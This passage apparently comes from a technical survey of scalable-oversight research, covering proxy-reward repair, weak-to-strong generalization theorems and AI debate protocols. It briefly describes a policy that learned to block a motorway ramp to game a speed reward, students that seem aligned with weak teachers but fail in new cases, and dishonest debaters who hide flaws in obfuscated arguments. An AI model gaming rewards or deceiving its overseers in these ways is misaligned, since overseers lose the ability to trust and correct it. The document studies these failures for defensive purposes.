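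The method did better in simulations than these theorems suggest. In one simulation, self-driving cars trained on a proxy that rewarded average speed had learned to block a motorway ramp so that nobody else could merge. Across four such tasks, repairing the proxy worked at least as well as learning a reward from scratch, usually with far fewer comparisons, and the final policies outperformed the reference policies. Neither guarantee applies to these experiments, because they left out the extra exploration and used noisy simulated preferences based on total reward. In a simulation of insulin treatment, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patients' outcomes worse again.

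## Weak-to-strong generalization: bounding the gain by the disagreement

Repairing a proxy works only if annotators can tell which run is better. When a model writes code that its supervisors cannot follow, some of their labels will be systematically wrong, and collecting more labels will repeat the same mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalization is a possible solution. It occurs when a strong model (the student), trained on labels from a weaker model (the teacher), becomes more accurate than the teacher.

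### The 2023 experiment

The idea comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a team at OpenAI that used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels for a task, had it label fresh examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could do, they also fine-tuned it on true labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

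(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when they were vastly larger than their teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. In reward modelling for ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

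The weak result is on the task that matters most for RLHF, and UK AISI lists weak-to-strong training of reward models among its research problems. Some simple changes to training helped. On the language tasks, adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradict the teacher, raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student. For reward models, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the conversation text without preference labels, then stopped the main training when the student performed best. Together these steps brought the share to 30–40%, but choosing when to stop required true labels.

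### Why a copy can beat the original

The training objective rewards agreement with the teacher, so a student that optimized it perfectly would reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expected this to happen with unlimited training data. In some of their runs with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. A student therefore improves on its teacher only if it disagrees with some of the teacher's labels and most of those labels are wrong.

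Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions under which this must happen. In their model, the task is to predict a number, and training adjusts only the last layer of the student's pretrained network. Let g be the true function, w the teacher's, and V the set of functions the student can represent. Write ‖a − b‖² for the average of (a(x) − b(x))² over inputs x. The theorem assumes that

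- V is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members;
- V contains g;
- training finds the function s in V that is closest to w.

The misfit is ‖s − w‖², the disagreement that remains between student and teacher after training. The theorem is

‖s − g‖² ≤ ‖w − g‖² − ‖s − w‖².

In words, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit.

The proof is short. For any t between 0 and 1, the mixture s + t(g − s) lies in V, so it cannot be closer to w than s is:

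‖s + t(g − s) − w‖² ≥ ‖s − w‖².

Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the average of a(x)b(x). Expanding the left side, cancelling ‖s − w‖² and dividing by t gives 2⟨g − s, s − w⟩ + t‖g − s‖² ≥ 0. Letting t go to zero leaves ⟨g − s, s − w⟩ ≥ 0, and therefore

‖g − w‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − w‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − w⟩ ≥ ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − w‖².

The student is the projection of the teacher onto V. The triangle formed by the truth, the student and the teacher has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student, so the side between the teacher and the truth is the longest.

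Two small cases show which of the teacher's errors the student corrects. Suppose two inputs are equally likely, both have a true value of 0, and the student can only predict the same number for both. If the teacher's labels are (2, 0), the teacher's error is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The closest constant is 1, so the student's error is 1, and the misfit is also 1. If the teacher's labels are (1, 1), the student copies them exactly. The misfit is 0 and both errors are 1, so the student gains nothing.

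The labels (2, 0) are the labels (1, 1) plus an error of (1, −1). A constant function cannot represent (1, −1), so the student drops the error and learns (1, 1). A student does not correct errors that it can represent, such as a shared bias towards length when it has a feature for length. Errors that follow no pattern in the student's features average out.

The student's function class V has to be large enough to contain the truth but too small to contain the teacher's mistakes, so enlarging it helps with the first requirement and hurts with the second. If V contains the teacher's function, the student just copies the teacher. A shortage of labels can have the same effect as a smaller V. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves, in an exactly solvable linear model, that a student of exactly the teacher's kind can outperform the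 teacher when labels are scarce.

### If the student cannot represent the truth

If the teacher's labels (2, 0) are instead correct, the student still predicts 1 for both inputs and the misfit is still 1, but the teacher's error is now 0 and the student's is 1. The misfit now measures how much worse the student is than the teacher, rather than how much better, even though the inputs, the teacher's labels and the student are the same as in the earlier case.

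The size of the problem depends on ε, the squared error of the best function in V. Repeating the proof with that function in place of g, and bounding the leftover term by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, gives

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2√(misfit · ε).

The student is therefore certain to improve if the misfit is more than 4ε. In the example with correct labels, ε is 1 and the bound is 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, which equals the student's error.

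Charikar and colleagues prove a version for finite data, which adds one term of order √ε and others that shrink as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of weak labels. Making those other terms ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels. The labels must also be on inputs the teacher wasn't trained on, because it may be unusually accurate on its training examples.

In simulations, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one was the teacher, the misfit instead matched the student's loss in accuracy. On real data, the extra terms were sometimes large. In one set of experiments predicting how well molecules dissolve in water, the teacher's error minus the misfit was −0.89, although a squared error cannot be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39. The difference was still useful for choosing among several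 teachers. It correctly identified the one with the best student on two of three molecular datasets, but computing it requires the teacher's true error.

### Other losses and other classes of student

Convexity holds for a linear last layer that predicts a number. Without convexity, the student can end up worse than the teacher even when it can represent the truth. If the true values are (0, 0), the teacher's labels are (2, 0), and the student can predict only (0, 0) or (3, 0), the student will pick (3, 0) because it is closer to the labels. Its mean squared error is then 4.5, compared with 2 for the teacher.

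Classifiers usually violate convexity, because they pass a linear score through a logistic function or its many-class equivalent, and a mixture of two such functions is generally not another one. They also use the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log of the probability given to the correct label, instead of the squared loss. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) deals with both problems.

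For the loss, they use Bregman divergences. Any strictly convex, differentiable function ψ defines one by

D(a, b) = ψ(a) − ψ(b) − ψ′(b)(a − b),

which is the gap at a between ψ and its tangent line at b. With ψ(a) = a² this is the squared difference, and with negative entropy it is the KL divergence. The projection argument works for all of them. Cross-entropy differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that depends on the task, so for a convex class that contains the truth, the student's cross-entropy is at most the teacher's minus KL(s ‖ w).

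For example, suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.5 on two inputs, the teacher gives 0.9 and 0.5, and the student must give the same probability to both. The constant that minimizes KL(s ‖ w) is 0.75. The cross-entropy falls from 0.949 for the teacher to 0.837 for the student, and the difference of 0.112 equals the misfit.

The guarantee applies to an unusual training objective, KL(s ‖ w), whereas standard training puts the teacher first and minimizes KL(w ‖ s). To handle the lack of convexity, Mulgund and Pabbaraju let the student average the outputs of k logistic layers, which adds an error of order 1/√k to the bound.

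Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this with k = 100, using GPT-2 as the teacher and larger versions of it as students. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss, as expected, but the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. A significant reason is that the students could not represent the truth, since even those trained on true labels kept a substantial loss. When they measured losses against the predictions of the best strong model instead of the truth, the gain followed the misfit more closely, but the student can by definition represent that target.

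### Averaging over teachers

The results so far treat the teacher as fixed. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, treat teacher and student as two dependent random outcomes of training, and need neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth. For squared loss, let W and S be the teacher's and student's predictions on an input whose true value is g. Then

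E(S − g)² = E(W − g)² − E(S − W)² + 2E[(S − g)(S − E[W | S])].

The last term contains E[W | S], the average prediction of all the teachers that could have led to this student, weighted by their probability. If the student's prediction equals this average, the last term is zero and the student's gain equals the misfit.

Suppose the true value is 0, and the teacher predicts 2 or 0 with equal probability, depending on its training examples. The teacher's expected squared error is 2, while a student that always predicts the average, 1, has a squared error of 1. If every possible teacher predicts 1, the student also predicts 1 and gains nothing. The student therefore removes the part of the error that varies between teachers and keeps the part they all share.

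The formula holds without the earlier assumptions because its last term accounts for them, and that term can cancel the gain. The formula also does not explain why a student that sees only one teacher's labels would end up at the average of all possible teachers. Xu and colleagues prove that very wide students reach this average in one ridge-regression model. In experiments with language models, they approximated the average by combining several teachers trained on separate data. This lowered the students' loss, mostly by reducing variance, but bias was much larger than variance, so most of the loss remained.

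Their version for cross-entropy includes the entropy of the student's predictions, which suggests confident students gain more. This fits the success of Burns and colleagues' confidence term. Xu and colleagues also found that reversing the direction of the cross-entropy makes training less sensitive to an unsure teacher. On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness, using the reversed loss only where the teacher was unsure raised a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 66.0% to 69.2%. It made almost no difference on a similar dataset about harmlessness.

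With either change, the student still depends on its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on a classifier's error after weak supervision, and concludes that the teacher must generalize well and give well-calibrated probabilities.

### Students that cannot fit the mistakes

In binary classification, whenever the student and teacher disagree, exactly one of them is right. The student's gain in accuracy over the teacher is therefore the share of examples on which it corrects the teacher minus the share on which it introduces a new error. The student is more accurate than the teacher only if it is right on more than half of the examples where they disagree.

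Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition that ensures this without any projection. (Hunter Lang is not the Lang of the work on partial observation.) Each input has a set of neighbours, such as the paraphrases of a sentence. A student is robust at an input if it gives the same label to all its neighbours. The data satisfy expansion with constant c if, roughly, any large enough set that makes up a fraction p of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours that make up at least a fraction cp of the mislabelled ones. This only has to hold for sets that some available student could get right.

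A robust student then has trouble copying the teacher's mistakes. If it is right on the correctly labelled examples, it must also be right on their mislabelled neighbours, where it therefore disagrees with the teacher.

The calculation for two labels takes a few lines. Let α be the teacher's error rate, d the rate at which student and teacher disagree, p the share of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right, and b the share of mislabelled examples that it gets right. Then

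d = (1 − α)(1 − p) + αb,
student's error = (1 − α)(1 − p) + α(1 − b) = d + α(1 − 2b).

For a fully robust student, expansion gives b ≥ cp. If the student also fits the weak labels reasonably well, p is at least 3/4, and so

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2).

If the teacher is wrong on 10% of examples, c is 0.9, and a robust student disagrees with the teacher on 10% of examples, then the student's error is at most 6.5%. A robust student could not disagree with this teacher on only 5% of examples. It would repeat at least half of the teacher's mistakes, so its error would be at least 5%, but the bound would limit its error to 1.5%.

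Perfect robustness is unrealistic, so Lang and colleagues extend the result to students that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours. This requires a stricter expansion condition, which cannot rely on a few unusual connections between examples.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that scores individual words can copy this rule perfectly by giving weight to those two words alone, and then it learns nothing else. They instead trained a linear classifier on a pretrained model's representation of the whole text, and this classifier could not fit the rule exactly. The table shows the worst of five training runs and uses a somewhat sharper version of the bound.

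| True sentiment | Expansion c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error | Student's error where the teacher gives no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but made no net improvement on positive reviews, where expansion was low. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the teacher had left unlabelled. Lang and colleagues prove a separate bound for unlabelled reviews, which requires these reviews to have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones.

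### What can be checked without true labels

A developer with no true labels can measure the misfit, the rate of disagreement and the student's robustness to paraphrase, but can't tell from these whether the student has improved. The labels (2, 0) are enough to prove this, since they lead to the same student and the same misfit whether they are right or wrong. To conclude that the student has improved, the developer needs an assumption about the truth that these measurements can't provide. For the misfit inequality, the assumption is that the student can represent the truth, or that ε is less than a quarter of the misfit.

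The other approach assumes expansion. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion, but the sample must have true labels to identify the teacher's mistakes. Finding the set of examples that expands least is also computationally intractable, so they retrained the student on many samples and took the lowest value they found, which can overestimate expansion.

If true labels are available, checking for a gain directly is easier than checking the conditions that would guarantee one. With two possible labels, only the examples on which the student and teacher disagree affect the comparison. If the student is right on 70 of 100 such examples, drawn at random, that is four standard errors above an even split and good evidence of a gain.

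When nobody can supply true labels for a task, developers have to extrapolate from tasks that have them. This assumes that the supervisors' mistakes are as difficult for the student to represent on the harder tasks as on the easier ones. Burns and colleagues give a reason to doubt this assumption. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors in their experiments, but those students had not been pretrained to imitate small models. A model pretrained on human writing has had much practice predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong, so it may find human mistakes easier to represent.

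## Weak-to-strong generalization: models that can be solved exactly

The misfit inequality takes the trained student as given, so it can't be used to predict when training will produce a student that disagrees with its teacher where the teacher is wrong, or how large the gain can be. To answer these questions, theorists use models simple enough for them to calculate the errors of both teacher and student. In most of these models, the teacher's function is a sum of components, and the student learns some components faster or more fully than others. The student outperforms the teacher if the components it learns well contain more of the truth than of the teacher's mistakes.

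### Wide students of narrow teachers

A random-feature network has two layers. The first has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the second. The network's strength is its width, the number of units in the first layer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study a narrow teacher that is as accurate as its width allows. A much wider student, whose output starts at zero, then learns from the teacher's predictions by gradient descent.

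For a very wide student, we can write every function as a sum of fixed patterns. After training for time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of the teacher's component along each pattern, where ψ is larger for simpler patterns. A student that trained forever would therefore copy the teacher, including its mistakes. But a narrow teacher's mistakes consist mostly of intricate patterns, so a student that stops at the right time has learned the simple patterns and few of the mistakes.

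Suppose the truth is a single simple pattern with a mean square of 1, and the teacher's squared error is 0.1. The teacher is the projection of the truth onto the functions it can represent, so it contains exactly 0.9 times the true pattern. The missing 0.1 contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to its error, and unwanted patterns contribute the other 0.09. A student that learns only the simple pattern from the teacher removes the 0.09 but keeps the 0.01, so its error is the square of the teacher's.

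Medvedev and colleagues prove that no stopping time can do better than this order of magnitude. The reason is geometric. Training multiplies each of the teacher's components by a factor between 0 and 1, so the student's function always lies in a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher's function. The truth lies outside this ball. If L is the teacher's error, the student's error is at least

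¼ · (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²,

which is close to L² when L is small. For L = 0.1 it is 0.0092. A chain of very wide students, each trained on the previous one's labels, does not escape the limit, because it only multiplies the components by more factors between 0 and 1. A pre-trained student can escape it, because its output does not start at zero.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) works out when the student reaches this limit. Inputs have d coordinates, the teacher has d^α units, and the true pattern is roughly a polynomial of degree k. If α is greater than k, the teacher's error is about d^(−(α − k)). The student learns the true pattern after training for a time of about d^(k+1), and by about d^(α+1) it has copied the teacher's mistakes. If training stops soon after the student learns the pattern,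 its error is the square of the teacher's. Stopping later gives a smaller improvement.

When the truth has several patterns, their best stopping times can conflict. In one example, the truth is mostly of degree 2 with a tiny part of degree 4, and the teacher has d⁵ units, enough to learn both. By the time the student has learned the tiny part, it has also copied the teacher's degree-4 mistakes about the main part. The best student's error is then about the teacher's error to the power 5/3. Ignoring constants, this would turn an error of 0.1 into 0.02 instead of 0.01.

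If the teacher has only d³ units, it cannot learn the degree-4 part at all. When that part makes up about 1/d of the truth, the teacher's and student's errors are both of order 1/d, and no stopping time gives more than a constant-factor gain. Although the student can remove mistakes that the teacher added, it cannot supply a part of the truth that is missing from the labels.

Oliveira and Paquette's results for standard networks rely on the unproved assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, but their simulations closely match the formulas. In a related model with a penalty on large weights, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that the student's test error can follow a better scaling law than the teacher's.

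### Noise, overlap and the number of labels

A teacher can also be wrong because the labels it learned from were noisy. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analyse this case for linear models on top of pre-trained features. The teacher uses d_w feature directions and learns from n noisy labels. The student uses d_s directions and learns from N weak labels. If the two share d_both directions and the noise has variance 1, the errors are roughly

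teacher: d_w/n
student: d_both/n + (d_s/N) · (d_w − d_both)/n.

In the shared directions, the student copies the teacher's noise. The rest of the teacher's noise acts like random label noise and averages out over the N weak labels. With 100 teacher directions and 1,000 noisy labels, the teacher's error is 0.1. A student with 20 directions, 5 of them shared, and 10,000 weak labels has an error of about 0.005. If all 20 are shared, its error is 0.02. If the student's features include all of the teacher's, its error is 0.1, no better than the teacher's.

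Dong and colleagues give the example of recognizing a car's brand. The teacher uses the car's design, which is complicated, and the student uses the logo. Noise in the teacher's training labels causes errors in how it classifies designs, but these errors are almost unrelated to logos, so the student can average them out. The error of 0.005 is below the quadratic limit of 0.01 because noise, unlike a lack of width, does not make the teacher systematically underestimate the truth. The formula assumes that both models can represent the truth almost exactly.

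The student may instead have better regularization, meaning a stronger penalty on large weights. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that this can be enough for the student to outperform its teacher in ridge regression, a linear method with such a penalty. Suppose a teacher estimates many equally important weights without bias, but noise gives it a mean squared error of 0.1 when the truth has a mean square of 1. A ridge student with plenty of the teacher's labels and the right penalty divides all the teacher's weights by 1.1, which lowers the error to 0.091. The gain here is small, and it disappears if the teacher's own penalty was already right.

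None of these advantages is necessary. In the first model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, teacher and student have the same features, use no penalty and train until they fit their labels exactly. When there are fewer weak labels than features, many functions fit the labels, and the student learns the one with the smallest weights. This function loses part of what the teacher learned. The student can be more accurate than the teacher if it has enough labels to avoid losing too much of the truth, but not so many that it keeps too much of the teacher's noise. The range of label counts that work depends on the noise and on how quickly the feature variances fall off, and it can split into two separate intervals. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the gain.

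*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) measures classification accuracy instead of squared error and finds a sharp transition in the student's accuracy. The teacher learns from n true labels and does barely better than guessing. The student learns from a larger number of weak labels, which the teacher produces. As n grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if the number of weak labels grows faster than a certain power of n, and 50% if that number grows more slowly. For one choice of parameters allowed by the theorem, the threshold is n^1.25, or about 5,600 weak labels for 1,000 true ones. These are limits for very large n, and in simulations with n = 50 the accuracy rises gradually.

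This student could represent the teacher's function exactly, so it could copy every mistake. It doesn't because the direction that determines the true label is much more prominent in the student's features than in the teacher's, while the teacher's mistakes are spread over a huge number of faint directions. A student that fits the labels with the smallest weights relies mostly on prominent directions, because they need less weight. But Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher once weak labels far outnumber features.

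A student with the same features as the teacher cannot make this jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. This is consistent with Zeinalpour and Najafi's result because squared error can improve without a change in accuracy. If the true value is 1 and the teacher predicts 3, halving the prediction reduces the squared error from 4 to 0.25, but a classifier that uses only the sign gives the same answer.

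Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a more general condition under which a student fits its weak labels almost perfectly and is still more accurate than the teacher on new inputs. Because the student and teacher disagree only on new inputs, a developer who measured the misfit on the student's training examples would find almost none and might wrongly conclude that the student was a copy of the teacher.

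### Learning a feature the teacher cannot detect

In all these models, the student's features are fixed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its own features. The data resemble images cut into patches. Some patches carry an easy signal, such as a dog's face, and others carry a hard one, such as its tail. The hard signal can appear with either a plus or a minus sign for the same label, so its contributions cancel in a linear model. The teacher is linear, and the student is a two-layer network that can use separate units for the two signs.

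In their simulation, 40% of examples contain only easy signals, 30% contain both kinds and 30% contain only hard ones. The student learns the hard signal as follows:

1. The teacher learns the easy signal. It labels the first two groups correctly and guesses on the third, which gives an accuracy of about 85%.
2. Of every 100 examples, 60 contain the hard signal. The teacher labels 45 of these correctly, 30 because they also contain an easy signal and 15 by luck. It labels the other 15 wrongly.
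3. Each correct label pushes the student to associate the hard signal with the right answer, and each wrong label pushes it the other way. The correct labels win.
4. The student then recognizes the hard signal in examples that contain nothing else, where the teacher can only guess.

The teacher never detects the hard signal, but its labels are correlated with that signal because some examples contain both signals. Oh and colleagues prove that the student's error becomes small if there are enough weak labels and enough examples with both signals. In the simulation with 75 examples, the student memorized the labels and did about as well as the teacher. With 2,000, it again fitted the wrong labels but did better than the teacher.

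With 20,000 examples, the student became almost perfect early in training and then got worse. Oh and colleagues suggest, without proof, that the correctly labelled examples hardly affect the gradient once the student fits them, while the wrongly labelled ones still do and gradually undo what the student has learned.

### What pre-training contributes

This student started from random weights. If pre-training has already given a student the right feature, the weak labels only have to select it. Suppose the student has 1,000 yes-or-no features, one of which is always right. The teacher is right 60% of the time, and its labels are otherwise unrelated to the features. The right feature then agrees with about 60% of the weak labels, and each of the others with about 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,303 weak labels are enough to ensure, with 99% confidence, that the right feature agrees with more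 than 55% of them and every other feature with less. The student then picks the right feature and makes no mistakes. Selecting one of 1,000 features takes only about 10 bits of information.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without such a start. In its model, the right answer depends on a single direction in d-dimensional space. A random starting direction has a correlation of about 1/√d with the right one, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. For a class of hard targets, a student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing from a number of examples proportional to d, even if the labels are correct.

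Yao and colleagues model pre-training as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to the right one, the student starts in a region where training on weak labels moves it towards the truth, until its distance from the truth reaches a level set by the supervisor's bias. The supervisor's own function fits the weak labels best, and if the supervisor is also inside the region, the bound on the student's squared distance from the truth is at least as large as the supervisor's squared distance. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only over supervisors outside the region.

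Yao and colleagues trained 154 pre-training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models, as reward models on labels from a smaller model of about a billion parameters. The earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. Later ones did better, and then the improvement levelled off. A checkpoint's success depended on how accurately a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from its internal activations, and this accuracy predicted success better than pre-training loss did.

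*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) allows training to change the features. The true reward is a sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input space. For each task, pre-training has already narrowed the direction to an s-dimensional subspace. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in one task's subspace, and a weak model that specializes in that task scores them. The student then finds the direction from about s^(3/2) scores, regardless of the input's full dimension.

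In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and 128-dimensional subspaces, units for the target task that started out well enough reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, while the units for another task barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning overwrote the other task, but it used inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, so part of the difference comes from the choice of inputs.

The student in this theorem surpasses the weak model by learning the weak model's task while keeping its other skills. The theorem does not guarantee that the student is more accurate than the weak model on that task, because the proof limits the student's alignment by the weak model's error. The analysis also covers only the network's first layer, so it does not show that the final rewards for the other tasks remain correct.

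### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

Developers often have several sources of weak labels, such as different models or groups of experts. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the most accurate source can be the wrong choice, because a student inherits some errors and filters out others.

The student in the earlier example must predict the same number for two inputs whose true value is 0. If a supervisor labels them (1, 1), the student predicts 1 and has the same mean squared error as the supervisor, 1. A second supervisor labels them (2, −2) and has a mean squared error of 4, but its student predicts 0 and has no error. The less accurate supervisor trains the better student because its errors cancel when the student fits one number to both labels.

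Li and Cai prove an exact formula for the student's error under squared loss when the student finds the function in a linear class closest to the supervisor's labels. The error equals what the student would have with true labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The same holds for weighted mixtures of supervisors. If the weights are chosen to make the combined labels as accurate as possible, the error that those labels add to the student's can be arbitrarily larger than with the weights that are best for the student.

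Unlabelled data are not enough to determine which supervisor to use, just as they are not enough to determine whether a student has improved. If the labels were the same but the true values were (1, 1), the first student would be perfect and the second would be wrong. Comparing supervisors with one another doesn't help either, because errors they share don't produce disagreements.

A modest number of true labels can resolve the remaining differences between the candidate students. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed depends on how many directions of difference are unresolved, which is at most the number of supervisors minus one, however large the student's representation is. In practice, this means using scarce expert time to check the students that different supervisors produce rather than to grade the supervisors.

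### How close the models are to human oversight

The models explain the teacher's mistakes in different ways.

| Model | Why the teacher makes mistakes | What stops the student from copying them |
|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | Too few units | Stopping early |
| Dong and colleagues | Noise in its training labels | Using different features |
| Moniri and Hassani | Too weak a penalty on large weights | A better penalty |
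| Zeinalpour and Najafi, first model | Noise in its training labels | A limited number of weak labels |
| Wu and Sahai | Too few true labels and less useful features | The mistakes lie in directions that are faint in its features |
| Oh and colleagues | It cannot detect the hard signal | Correct labels outnumber wrong ones wherever the hard signal appears |

Human mistakes often have other causes. People may prefer confident answers, follow a flawed guideline or miss a subtle bug, and many of them make the same mistake. Li and Cai's theorem covers such systematic errors because it does not assume that errors are random or average to zero. The result is mostly discouraging, because the student inherits every error it can represent.

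Oh and colleagues' result also depends on their linear teacher being right on exactly half of the examples that contain only hard signals. If it were wrong on all of them, 30 examples with the hard signal would have correct labels and 30 would have wrong ones. Training on those labels would then not favor learning the hard signal correctly, and the student might learn it in reverse. A human overseer who does not understand a problem may well be wrong more than half the time, especially if the wrong answers are more persuasive.

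Overseers may be able to label only the easy cases. Wu and Sahai distinguish this problem, easy-to-hard generalization, from their own, where the teacher labels every case but gets some wrong. Every model in the table draws the student's training inputs from the same distribution as its test inputs, so none covers labels on easy cases alone. In Oh and colleagues' example, removing the inputs that contain only hard signals would leave the student with 30 correct labels for the hard signal and no wrong ones. Also removing the inputs that contain both signals would leave it with no examples of the hard signal. This suggests that labels on easy cases can be enough if those cases also contain the features needed for the hard ones.

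In several of the models, the student can represent its overseer's mistakes. This is true of Medvedev and colleagues' very wide student and of Wu and Sahai's, but in both models the mistakes are harder to learn than the truth. Human mistakes may not be harder to learn for a language model pretrained on human writing. In the example with 1,000 features, suppose we add a feature that predicts what the teacher will say, and so agrees with every weak label. The right feature agrees with only 60% of them, so the student picks the added feature, and more labels make this choice more certain. Wu and Sahai expect that the student in their model will similarly imitate the teacher if the teacher's mistakes are moderately prominent in the student's features, but they have not proved it.

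The models do not cover a student that fails to cooperate. In each, the student is a function that a fixed training rule produces from the weak labels, with no goals of its own and no way to tell whether anyone is checking its answers. Test inputs also come from the training distribution, which rules out a student that behaves differently once the labels stop. The evidence on this problem comes from experiments. Dong and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which strong models appeared to be aligned with their weak teachers but failed in new or conflicting cases.

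## Learning from a judge of debates

In weak-to-strong generalization, the overseer labels answers without help. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), has two AI systems argue against each other before the overseer decides. In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The overseer may not have thought about passports, but now only has to check Bob's last claim. The winner gets the reward, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

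### What complexity theory proves

Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). She must also state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, the other debater, picks it. They then split that half in the same way. After 40 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

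This proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that nobody can find. Suppose Alice claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime, splits the possible factors into 100 ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of the 100 claims is false. But Bob would have to factor the number to find out which.

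*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the task, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little of the transcript. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough: 20 to learn which gate Bob disputes, and 3 for its inputs and output. However, Alice still has to write out every step.

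*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate that lets Alice give only part of the argument. Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims, and Alice earns a reward by showing that a probability is wrong. In the factoring example, Bob can give each range a 1% chance of containing a factor, and Alice cannot point to a large error. An honest Alice can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. The first version of the main theorem was wrong, and a July 2026 revision fixed it with a new definition of stability.

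Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice names 66 that she says do. Each of the 66 is a subclaim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's subclaims are false. Bob doesn't know which ones, but if he picks one at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of picking a false one. If Alice names only 50 papers, his chance could be as low as 2%, so the rules make Alice lose for relying on such a fragile argument. If each subclaim is broken down in the same way, for five levels in total, one run of the debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least about 1 in 880. Checking everything would take 99⁵ judgements, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human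 judgement as a black box can do better by more than a constant factor.

### A verifier that the debaters have to learn

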